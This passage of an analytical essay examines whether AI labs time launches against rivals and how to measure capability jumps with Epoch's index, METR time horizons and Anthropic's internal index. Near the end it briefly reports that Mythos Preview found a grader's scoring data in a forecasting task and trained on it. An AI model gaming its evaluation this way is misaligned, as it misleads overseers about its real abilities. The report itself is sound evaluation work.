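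Wrapping late launches around to the start creates a different problem, because it puts the last month of the record next to the first. Harris avoids this by sliding one series against the middle portion of the other, without wrapping. If the analyst slides it up to N days in each direction, the real alignment must rank among the best 0.05 × (N + 1) positions to pass the 5% threshold. With N = 150, that means the top seven of 301 positions. The drawback is that 300 days of one lab's record are used only to make room for sliding.

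Harris also warns that data used to design the measure of association should not then be used to judge its significance. Most people who discuss launch timing break this rule. For example, they notice four launches in 25 days, choose 25 days as the window, and then ask how unlikely that is. A sounder approach would be to choose the window now and apply it to launches in 2027.

### Telling holidays from rivals

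Shifting the launch dates also moves them away from holidays and conferences. If the real dates had more close pairs than the shifted ones, the cause could be competition or a shared calendar, and the count alone wouldn't show which.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when two nerve cells fire together, since both may have become more active at the same time. *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony* describes a method that moves each of one cell's firings separately by a small random amount, rather than moving the whole sequence together. This destroys precise matches but leaves busy and quiet periods where they were. If the real data contain more matches than the shifted data, a slow change in overall activity cannot explain the extra matches.

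Moving each AI launch by up to two weeks in either direction would keep the December lull and the February rush roughly in place. Doing this to the 2025–26 list, moving one launch in each pair, gives an average of 8.1 pairs within a week of each other, compared with the actual count of eight. So those launches were no closer together than chance would make them, even allowing for crowded and quiet months. Choosing how far to move launches requires judgement, because shifts that are too small preserve the coincidences being tested and shifts that are too large erase the holiday lull.

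The same concern affects studies that use launch dates for other purposes. Björkegren tests whether bond yields move unusually around launches by comparing them with yields around randomly chosen business days. The conclusion depends on launch dates being unrelated to other influences on yields, and Björkegren acknowledges that the dates could be related to market movements for other reasons. A calendar shared by labs and markets would be one such reason.

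All these tests have limited power to detect competition between labs. Chance alone would produce an average of 7.5 close pairs on the 2025–26 list, typically varying by about three in either direction, so the total would have looked suspicious only at roughly 13 pairs. Labs could have timed three or four launches against their rivals in those ten months without the total standing out. Finding those cases takes evidence about individual launches, such as a date that a lab changed at short notice.

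## Recognising launches timed against rivals

A lab with a nearly finished model can usually choose among several launch dates over the next few weeks, and a rival's plans can make some of them more attractive. Labs seldom admit to timing launches this way, so outsiders have to infer it from leaked schedules and from what was or wasn't ready on launch day.

### Why a lab would move a date

A lab that launches alongside a better-known rival may get little attention, as Anthropic found in March 2023. *Racing to Release*, the study of modified open-weight models mentioned above, tried to measure the effect of poor timing. It took the 100 most downloaded base models from each month of 2024 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, and traced the modified versions, or derivatives, that other developers released within a year of each one. Removing likely spam left 66,935 derivatives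 of 805 base models.

The study measured recognition by the number of likes each derivative received on the site. It compared this with how many days after its base model the derivative appeared and how many derivatives of the same base model came out that week, controlling for downloads of both the derivative and the base model. The estimates imply that a derivative gets roughly 3% fewer likes for each month it is delayed, and about 4.5% fewer each time the number of derivatives released that week doubles. When the analysis was run separately for base models from each month of 2024, delay was associated with fewer likes in 11 of the 12 months and crowding in 10, though the crowding effect was statistically significant in only seven.

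The delay effect is probably overstated. The researchers collected all the data on 3 February 2026, and Hugging Face shows only running totals. By then, a derivative from January 2025 had been collecting likes for 13 months, and one from December 2025 for about two. Controlling for downloads, which also build up over time, only partly corrects for this difference in age.

Not much of this carries over to flagship models. Derivatives of one base model are often close substitutes from small teams that can't afford advertising, whereas a new Claude or GPT gets press coverage in any week. Likes are also a poor stand-in for revenue. The study measured only how much bad timing hurts a release, not whether any developer changed a date to avoid it. At most, it supports the idea that releasing early, and in a week without rival launches, helps.

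Winning contracts is a stronger motive for a company that sells to businesses. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists what a customer has to redo when it changes supplier, including software integrations, access permissions and its own tests. A customer that has just switched is unlikely to switch back soon, so a lab benefits from launching before large customers commit. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, describes coding as one of the most competitive business uses of AI and writes that OpenAI was no doubt hoping GPT-5.2 would win customers back from Claude. But because switching is so much work, a lab loses few existing customers by launching a week late.

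Labs also have investors to think about. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion in late 2025. Taboga found that futures tied to OpenAI's value fell 5.0% between 15 and 17 July 2026, around Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, and those tied to Anthropic fell 1.8%. Shares in Zhipu, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, fell 35.1%. Taboga warns that other news, including company earnings and renewed fighting between the US and Iran, moved prices on the same days.

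A lab with the best score on a benchmark may not have long to advertise it. The typical leader on Epoch AI's index keeps its place for about seven weeks, and the lead on a single test can be shorter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 launched with the highest score so far on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding and command-line work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI counters Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.3 Codex* called the lead short-lived because OpenAI announced its own model within hours. However, the article supports this with OpenAI's statements about speed and reasoning, and gives no higher score on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

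### November and December 2025

xAI launched Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, first Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. Its account leaves out Grok 4.1, which came out a day before Gemini 3 and so can't have been a reply to it, though xAI may have wanted to get in first. For xAI, Google and Anthropic there is little to go on beyond the dates. Much more is known about OpenAI.

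On Monday 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He delayed several projects to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT. According to Fortune, he also wrote that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

That Friday, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to the 9th, and TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* repeats that account. 9to5Mac quotes The Verge's reporter, Tom Warren, who wrote that the model was ready and that OpenAI planned it as its first response to Gemini 3. OpenAI released the model two days after the date Warren gave.

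Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters, however, that the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 but was not why it was coming out that week. She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months. Executives added that test customers, including the legal startup Harvey and the note-taking company Notion, had already had it for several weeks. Kahn points out that this would mean OpenAI finished the model before the code red.

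These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI had already chosen the release week when it declared the code red, since it promised a model for the following week in the same memo. Simo could be right that the code red didn't determine the date, but Gemini 3 still could have, because it had come out almost two weeks before the memo. The customer trials don't settle whether it did. If "several weeks" means three, they began around 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 came out, but if it means four or more, they began before the release.

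Simo had an obvious reason to play down talk of panic, while The Verge's sources were anonymous. OpenAI probably did bring the launch forward, but not by much. Labs rarely launch in the last week of December, so "later this month" probably meant a week or so later. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, an unusually short gap given that GPT-5.1 had come out three months after GPT-5. The short gap fits an early launch, but it also fits the general move towards smaller, more frequent upgrades.

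### 5 February 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, within minutes of each other. El Español's *La guerra entre ChatGPT y Claude se agrava* (2026) reported that both companies had scheduled their launches for 10:00 Pacific time and that Anthropic launched 15 minutes early. The article gives no source for this and quotes nobody at either company confirming it, though the information probably comes from TechCrunch, which El Español credits for other parts of the story.

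If the report is right, OpenAI launched when it had already planned to, and Anthropic moved its launch. Many headlines would then have been wrong to present OpenAI as responding to Anthropic because OpenAI's model came out second. This mistake is easy to make when you know only the order of two launches.

It is less clear why the two companies chose the same day. A report excerpted by OODA Loop called the launches "synchronized", but that word doesn't explain the timing. One possible explanation is the Super Bowl on Sunday 8 February, when both companies were due to run advertisements. Anthropic's campaign contrasted Claude, which has no ads, with ChatGPT, where OpenAI had decided to put ads in the free version. Altman called the campaign "funny" but "clearly dishonest", Fortune (2026) reported. Each company had a good reason to launch that week even if it knew nothing about the other's plans.

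Two labs launching on the same day takes coordination or luck, though launching at the same hour means little if both usually launch in the morning. One lab may have learned the other's date, perhaps from a reporter or a shared customer, but that is a guess.

GPT-5.3-Codex was not made in response to Opus 4.6. OpenAI's staff had used early versions to find bugs in the model and evaluate it during development. Altman wrote on launch day that using the model had let OpenAI ship it much faster, so by his account a working version existed well before then.

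### July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days later. Taboga counts Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash among several rapid American responses, and notes that Opus 5 overtook Kimi K3 to top a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

But by Taboga's own figures, Kimi K3 ranked third on that leaderboard, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had not taken the lead from Anthropic. To support the idea that Anthropic was responding, Taboga compares Kimi K3 with Claude Opus 4.5, which was eight months old by then. If Kimi K3 threatened Anthropic, it was more likely on price. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models read), against $10 for Fable 5. Opus 5 cost $5, the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic did not cut its Opus price in reply.

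People were also expecting a new Anthropic model before Moonshot's announcement. On 8 July a developer posted screenshots showing an unannounced model called "Claude Honeycomb EAP" in the menu of Cursor, a popular coding program. The entry disappeared within hours. Valletta Software's *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026), last updated on 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, explains why some people took the model for Opus 5 and expected a launch by the end of the month. Anthropic had said nothing, and the date was one person's inference from the menu entry. Models have appeared in Cursor before and then never launched. Still, that person predicted the launch to within about a week without knowing about Kimi K3.

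The launch also fitted Anthropic's own schedule. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June and Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026) counts Opus 5 as the next in the series. The gaps between the four launches were 12, 21 and 24 days. A lab launching that often will release something within eight days of a randomly chosen date about 40% of the time.

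Anthropic also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to Moonshot. It was struggling to meet demand for Fable 5 and planned to start charging subscribers separately for it, a change it had already postponed twice, most recently to 19 July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the new model as close to Fable 5 at half the price and announces it as the default on the Max subscription. Kimi K3 may have affected the exact day of the launch, but everything Anthropic did that month can be explained without it.

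### What the signs are worth

A changed date or time is the best evidence of competitive timing, especially if someone reports it before the launch. The Verge published its account of GPT-5.2 six days before the launch, so readers could check it against what OpenAI did. El Español reported the 15-minute change the day after, too late for that check. The size of the change also matters, because bringing a launch forward by ten days could cut testing short, while 15 minutes makes no difference to the model.

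A feature missing at launch is weaker evidence that a lab rushed to match a rival. thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* notes that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.3-Codex only inside its own coding product. Altman announced on 9 February that it was reaching Cursor, GitHub and VS Code. OpenAI could have launched before it was ready in order to match Anthropic, or it could have limited access for safety. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was applying extra precautions because of the model's cybersecurity skills. Kimi K3 launched without its weights, but Moonshot had said from the start that they would follow later. A missing feature means more if the lab had promised it for launch day or normally includes it at launch.

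Moonshot also had to stop taking new subscribers within days of the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company that launched in a hurry might run into this problem, but so might one with an unexpectedly popular product.

A late system card suggests that a lab set its launch date before it had finished documenting its tests. None of Anthropic's launches in these three episodes shows this for certain, and two point the other way. Opus 4.6 came with a 212-page card. The Opus 5 card is dated to launch day, runs to more than 190 pages, and includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the results of monitoring the model while Anthropic's staff used it. Anthropic would have found it very difficult to do all that in the eight days after Kimi K3. A long, complete card at launch is therefore fairly good evidence that a lab had been preparing to launch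 around that time. A late card is weaker evidence, since a lab may be slow to document its tests even when no rival is involved.

A lab that briefs reporters before a launch has usually settled on a date, so advance briefings suggest that the launch isn't a last-minute reply to a rival. Simo and other executives spoke to reporters about GPT-5.2, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman held a briefing for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But briefings also let more people know the date, so rivals are more likely to hear about it.

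Labs can also get hints of a rival's upcoming launch from public rumours. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes a group of accounts on X that look for unreleased models in test versions and software code, and warns that the rumours are sometimes wrong. Such rumours make it harder to tell whether a lab was replying to a rival's launch or trying to get in first, because either lab could have acted on a rumour about the other.

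The most useful evidence of whether a lab *made* a model in response to a rival is the date someone outside the lab first used it. If the Honeycomb screenshots do show Opus 5, a working version was in Cursor eight days before Kimi K3 launched. GPT-5.2's test customers had it before the code red, and perhaps before Gemini 3 launched.

### Do labs keep finished models in reserve?

Some commentators think American labs keep a stock of finished models to release whenever a competitor catches up. In the October 2026 paper on Kimi K3, Taboga concludes that the sequence of releases is consistent with this claim, but that no public evidence confirms it.

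Labs have launched models soon after a rival's often enough to make people suspect deliberate timing, but chance alone would produce many such pairs. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 a week after Anthropic's latest model. Both companies launched models again on 22 September 2026, and Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, described OpenAI's two cheaper GPT-6 models as a response.

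The main objection to the theory is that holding back a finished model wastes its lead. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a model that is three points ahead of every public model when a lab finishes it would lose that lead in about 11 weeks. During that time the lab earns no revenue from it, and a rival may get the credit for reaching that level first. Claude lost ground this way while Anthropic held it back in 2022.

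In the meantime, the lab can still use the model for research and distillation. Axios reported a theory from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Patel offered no proof. If labs do work this way, they will have strong unreleased models at almost any time, but they aren't necessarily saving them to answer competitors. They may also hold models back for safety reasons or because they can't serve them to enough customers.

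The three episodes give the theory little support. If OpenAI had been holding a finished answer to Gemini 3 in reserve, it would hardly have needed 23 days and a company-wide emergency to release it. Anthropic gives Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends, as May 2026, and must have completed training and testing between then and 24 July. Opus 5 can therefore have been in reserve for a few weeks at most.

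A weaker version of the theory fits better. Labs release models so often that they nearly always have one in the final stages of testing, and when a rival launches, they can bring the next one forward by a few days or weeks. They give up little by doing this, because they were going to release it soon anyway. This would explain the reports about GPT-5.2 without assuming that any lab left a finished model unused for months.

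Better dates could help test whether labs hold finished models in reserve or only bring forward those that are nearly ready. If labs hold models in reserve, some of the models released just after a rival's should have unusually old training data, or system cards describing tests that finished long before the launch. If labs only bring forward what is nearly ready, those models should look like any others, except that they will come sooner than usual after the lab's previous launch, and the next launch may take longer than usual.

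### What a quick reply proves

If a lab launches a model eight days after a rival, it had at most eight days of work left on the model when the rival launched, so it cannot have built the model by copying the rival's.

As in March 2023, the timing doesn't show how long the second model had existed, or when the lab discovered what made it better. Simo said GPT-5.2 took many months to build, and OpenAI said it included improvements to pretraining, which must have come well before the final weeks of testing.

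## Measuring how large a step a new model is

A launch date doesn't show how much better the new model is. Measuring the improvement requires a scale that works for both old and new models, and a sense of how much improvement to expect in the time between them. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to provide the scale. It becomes saturated once models answer nearly every question correctly. Testers then write a harder benchmark, and scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

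### Putting different tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Although each definition depends on the other, the method works if enough models have taken more than one test. It is close to item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers.

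For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A model's expected score depends on its capability c, the benchmark's difficulty d, and a steepness a:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(c − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a steepness of 0.2, and one model scores 73% on A and 27% on B. By the formula, A's difficulty is 5 points below that model's capability and B's is 5 points above it, so B is 10 points harder than A. If a second model takes only A and scores 50%, and a third takes only B and scores 50%, the third is 10 points ahead of the second, although they have no test in common. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and steepness at once from all the scores it has, so new results can reverse the order of older models.

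The fitted scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between them. At the top score's usual pace of about 14 points a year, one point is a little under four weeks of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points matched roughly one doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as the evaluation group METR measures it.

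Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a 10-point jump is in theory as impressive from 140 as from 100. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that nobody can build such a scale from benchmarks, because scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. A small rise in score might mean a giant leap in ability or hardly any. That seems right about ability in the everyday sense. The objection matters less for estimates in months, which compare a step with how fast the same index rose before, but these still assume that a point on the index represents as large a gain now as it did then.

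The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a score of 156.1, with an interval from 153.4 to 164.0. The interval extends much further above the score than below it, probably because few tests are hard enough to rule out a higher score.

### Measuring in hours of human work

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR uses human working time to measure models. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the model on all the tasks, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The original study combined three sets of tasks, ranging from software steps that take a second to research problems that take an expert a working day. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, GPT-4's about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 50 minutes.

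The tasks come mostly from software engineering and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated their "messiness" out of 16, and they averaged 3.2. None scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A 10-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 10 hours.

The error bars on recent models' time horizons are very wide. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%. Success therefore falls off slowly as tasks get longer, and a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. With only ten 14-hour tasks, one more success would raise the model's success rate on them from 50% to 60%, and a curve of the same shape would then put its horizon at about 30 hours.

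METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, the interval spans eight months of progress. It also includes Opus 4.6's 14 hours, so on this measure alone the step between the two models could be anything from zero to about two doublings.

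Two people had estimated the result from Anthropic's benchmark scores. Todd expected about 40 hours and noted that this would be beyond METR's scale, because its longest task takes 30 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, well outside the interval METR reported. By June the measure had nearly reached its limit. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported, in the assessment that Anthropic published, that these tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

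### How far a model is above the trend

A score means little without the time since the last one. An on-trend lab should gain about 2 points on Epoch AI's index in two months and 7 in six, so a large step after a long wait may be perfectly ordinary. The surplus over the trend allows for this:

1. Choose one index and one group of models, either a single lab's or the whole field's.
2. Keep only the models that set a record when they came out. Fit a straight line to their scores by release date, stopping before the new model.
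3. Extend the line to the new model's release date to get its expected score.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.
5. Divide the difference by the line's yearly rise and multiply by 12 to get the surplus in months.

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic scored the model on AECI, its own version of the index, which draws on roughly 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores because few models and benchmarks appear in both its data and Epoch AI's. Anthropic uses each model's best-scoring configuration and drops any model that doesn't set a new record.

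The scores of Anthropic's models had risen along a nearly straight line for two years. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, and about 161 for Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months instead of two.

The same post gives a second figure, 8.6 months. To get it, Anthropic fits one line up to a chosen model (the breakpoint) and another line after it, then divides the second slope by the first. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the slopes are 15.7 and 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.3, so two months at the new pace equal 8.6 months at the old one.

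The two figures should agree, since a slope is a rise divided by a time, but 61 days at 67.4 points a year adds 11 points, not 8. According to the post, its reading of the chart may be off. Alternatively, Anthropic may have dated Mythos Preview earlier than its announcement. An 8-point rise at that pace takes 43 days, which would date the model to about 20 March, and staff had been using a version of it since 24 February.

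A later Anthropic figure supports the smaller step. A reader of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line rising 13.6 points a year. Two months of progress at that rate adds 2.3 points, so if Opus 4.6 was on the line, the total step from it to Mythos Preview was 8.1 points.

| Calculation | Numbers used | Months ahead of the old trend |
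|---|---|---|
| Step since Opus 4.6 | 8 points at 15.7 a year, less the 2 months that passed | 4.1 |
| Slope ratio, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 4.3 times the old pace for 2 months | 6.6 |
| Slope ratio, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times the old pace for 4.4 months | 3.8 |
| Surplus over the fitted line | 5.8 points at 13.6 a year | 5.1 |

A lab that makes six months of progress in two months is four months ahead of schedule, though headlines tend to quote the six-month figure. In months ahead of schedule, the results of the four calculations range from about four to seven.

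The slope ratios differ far more, from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the second line starts, because an earlier breakpoint averages the jump with the ordinary months before it. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in date. Dating Mythos Preview by its first internal use on 24 February, but Opus 4.6 by its public launch, would shorten the gap between them from 61 days to 19. The 8-point gain would then give a ratio of nearly 10, about three times as high, while the surplus would rise by only a third, from 5.4 points to 7.2. Mixing internal and public dates is a mistake, but it distorts the surplus much less than the ratio. The ratio is useful for judging whether progress has accelerated if several models follow the breakpoint. With only one, it mainly measures how soon that model came out.

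### Was Mythos Preview on trend?

Todd reported a competing interpretation, that Mythos Preview was on trend. Epoch AI had published no score for it, so outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161. Todd had heard that this was slightly too high because Anthropic had set its scale by giving 130 to a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original. Anthropic wrote in July that it used the original June 2024 version to set the scale. Either it had corrected the scale by then or Todd's informant was wrong.

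A reader pointed out under Todd's post that both readings rest on the same data, so the converted score is not an independent check on Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks overstate how good its own models are, both readings share the error. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that the conversion, which someone made with Claude's help, seems to contain at least one wrong score.

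The readings differ mainly in which models they compare Mythos Preview with. Anthropic's line includes only its own models, which had been behind. Epoch AI scored Opus 4.6 at 155.3, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 157.7 a month later. A line for the whole field, starting at GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.2 in December 2025 and rising 14 points a year, gives an expected top score of 158.7 on 7 April. A score of 161 for Mythos Preview would be a little over 2 points above that line, or two months ahead, though much of the gap could be error in the conversion. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 sixteen days later, almost exactly on the line.

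Both readings can therefore be right. Anthropic jumped by about five months relative to its own past, which took it from slightly behind the best public models to slightly ahead of them. Todd lists catching up as one possible explanation. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thinks it is correct to compare Claude models with one another. That comparison is right for working out whether something changed inside Anthropic, while the field's trend line shows how far the best available AI has moved. Comparing a lab's models with one another can be expected to show a larger jump after the lab has lagged behind the field.

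The measured size of a step also depends on which benchmarks an index includes. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, meaning multi-step work with tools, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. A model can also make a very large step in one skill and an ordinary one overall. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* uses a separate index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and finds that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anthropic gave three models 250 attempts each at exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser's code. Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of them, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Opus 4.7 in 1.2%. Yet in the same document, Anthropic scored Mythos Preview only 2.8 points above Opus 4.8 on AECI.

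One number may not be enough to measure how large a step a new model is. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces a single measure of capability with four separate skills, partly because some benchmarks that people find trivial are hard for models. Separate skills could let an observer see which one jumped, but each estimate rests on fewer tests, so its error bars are wider.

### The months after the jump

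Later models could show whether the step was a single jump or the start of faster progress. Anthropic argued that if each new model were now speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should be even further above the old trend line. In June it scored Mythos 5 at 161.3, compared with a revised 158.9 for Mythos Preview. That gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks equals about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the trend line had moved up without getting steeper.

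The next two scores were even flatter. Opus 5 scored 162.1 in July, which Anthropic called statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's score. In September, Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 and described it as above the historical line and on roughly the same trend since Mythos Preview. At the old pace, the score would have risen 3 or 4 points between June and September, so some of the surplus over the historical line may have gone. But each score comes from a new fit with a different set of tests, and the intervals are 8 to 11 points wide.

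Refitting also lowered the April result for Mythos Preview by about two points, from about 161 (read off a chart) to 158.9 by June. Anthropic correctly described such shifts as well within its error bars, but two points is a quarter of the step people were arguing about.

### What distorts the scores

Saturation makes steps near the top of a benchmark harder to measure. In the logistic example above, going from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.2 points of capability, while going from 98% to 99% implies 3.5. A single mislabelled question near the top can therefore shift the estimate by three months of progress. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could help estimate its score precisely. It has since been dropping saturated tests, and in July it removed one on reproducing known software vulnerabilities. Its older set of automated research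 tasks stopped being informative when recent models passed the expert thresholds on nearly all of them.

Training on material that resembles the tests inflates scores without improving the model much at anything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. A 2026 analysis, using mostly Epoch AI data, tried to measure the difference by separating public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, from private ones.

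The analysis covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For every 5% step in score on each benchmark, it measured the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones.

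The extra four months would amount to almost 5 points at Epoch AI's pace, comparable to the Mythos Preview surplus. Training on the tests need not explain all four months. Researchers who want to keep private questions secret run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve slightly degraded versions, and that would make the models look worse on private benchmarks. Some "private" benchmarks had also partly leaked to closed labs. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first judgements about which data points to accept, and the researchers overruled only some of them. Still, the gap between open and closed models differs so much between public and private benchmarks that a surplus on public benchmarks alone deserves suspicion, especially for an open-weight model.

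The choice between points and months also matters for open models. Epoch AI puts them an average of 8 points behind the closed frontier in 2026, but only four months behind. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ partly because the gap in points grows as soon as a better closed model comes out, while the lag in months is measured from when a closed model first matched the open model's score. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, it was 6.1 points behind the best closed score. Three days later, the release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.8 points, but Kimi K2.6's lag in months stayed the same.

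Labs also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI counters this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether a model does well or badly. No outsider can do the same for AECI. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The number of tests has also varied between models, from 11 for Opus 4.8 to 67 for Mythos 5.

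Test settings can affect a score more than the choice of model does. One of Anthropic's tasks asks a model to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup and Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. An outsider who saw only the 399 and 427 figures, without the settings, would conclude that Opus 4.6, the older model, was better.

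Hardware can also change how large the gap between two models appears. Another of Anthropic's tasks measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, and until June the runs had used whatever type of processor was available. When Anthropic re-ran the task on one fixed type, Mythos Preview's result improved by 43% and Opus 4.6's by 2%, so Mythos Preview's advantage over the older model grew from 1.4 times to 2.0 times. Cheating can affect results too. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used for scoring and trained on it, and Anthropic threw out those attempts.

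Finally, jumps look smaller and later on public charts because the charts leave out internal models. A chart limited to generally released Claude models would not show the jump until Fable 5 on 9 June, four months after Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 is assigned the same 161 points as Mythos 5, since they share an underlying model, the gain over Opus 4.6 is 8 points in four months, which is only about two months ahead of the old trend. With Mythos Preview on the chart in April, the lead is four months or more.

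### Small steps by several labs

Between 5 February and 16 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released six models that Epoch AI scored between 155.1 and 156.6. They were GPT-5.3-Codex, Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Muse Spark and Opus 4.7, and their intervals all overlap. Only GPT-5.4 Pro scored slightly higher, at 157.7. On a chart, this incremental progress appears as a cluster of dots from different labs, rising more slowly than the number of launches suggests. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, because an error in a test's difficulty moves both scores together. But at 14 points a year, two months of progress is just over 2 points, too little to see reliably in any one launch.

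Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 scored 4 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, enough to tie with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for first place. On Epoch AI's index, the gain was 0.9 points. The two indexes use different units, so these gains can't be compared directly, and each should be judged against the past trend on its own index.

Several small steps can look like one large one when launches cluster and people add up each lab's improvement. On Epoch AI's scores for late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 6.7 points above Google's June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.5 was 2.7 above Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 was 4.0 above GPT-5.1. Those gains add up to 13.4 points in under four weeks, nearly a year's worth at the usual pace, but most of that was labs catching up with one another. GPT-5.2 Pro in December scored 4.2 points above GPT-5 in August,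 and the usual pace would have given 4.8. Even Google's step was close to normal for the five months since its older model.

Combining the best scores from different tests creates a similar illusion, because it can describe a model that no lab has built. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Hindustan Times reported that it led a coding benchmark with 69.9%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 65.5%, but trailed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows, 51.4% to 53.9%.

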